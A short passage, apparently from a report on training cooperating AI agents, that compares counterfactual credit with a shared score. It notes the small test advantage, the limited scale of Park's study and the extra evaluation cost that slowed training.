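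The difference in the gap is clearer than the difference in the tests, where the advantage over the shared score is about one and a half standard errors. Park used one pair of models and 50 test problems, with five training runs for each rule. Counterfactual credit also required the monitor to run an extra evaluation for every agent in every run, so the teams that used it were the slowest to train.
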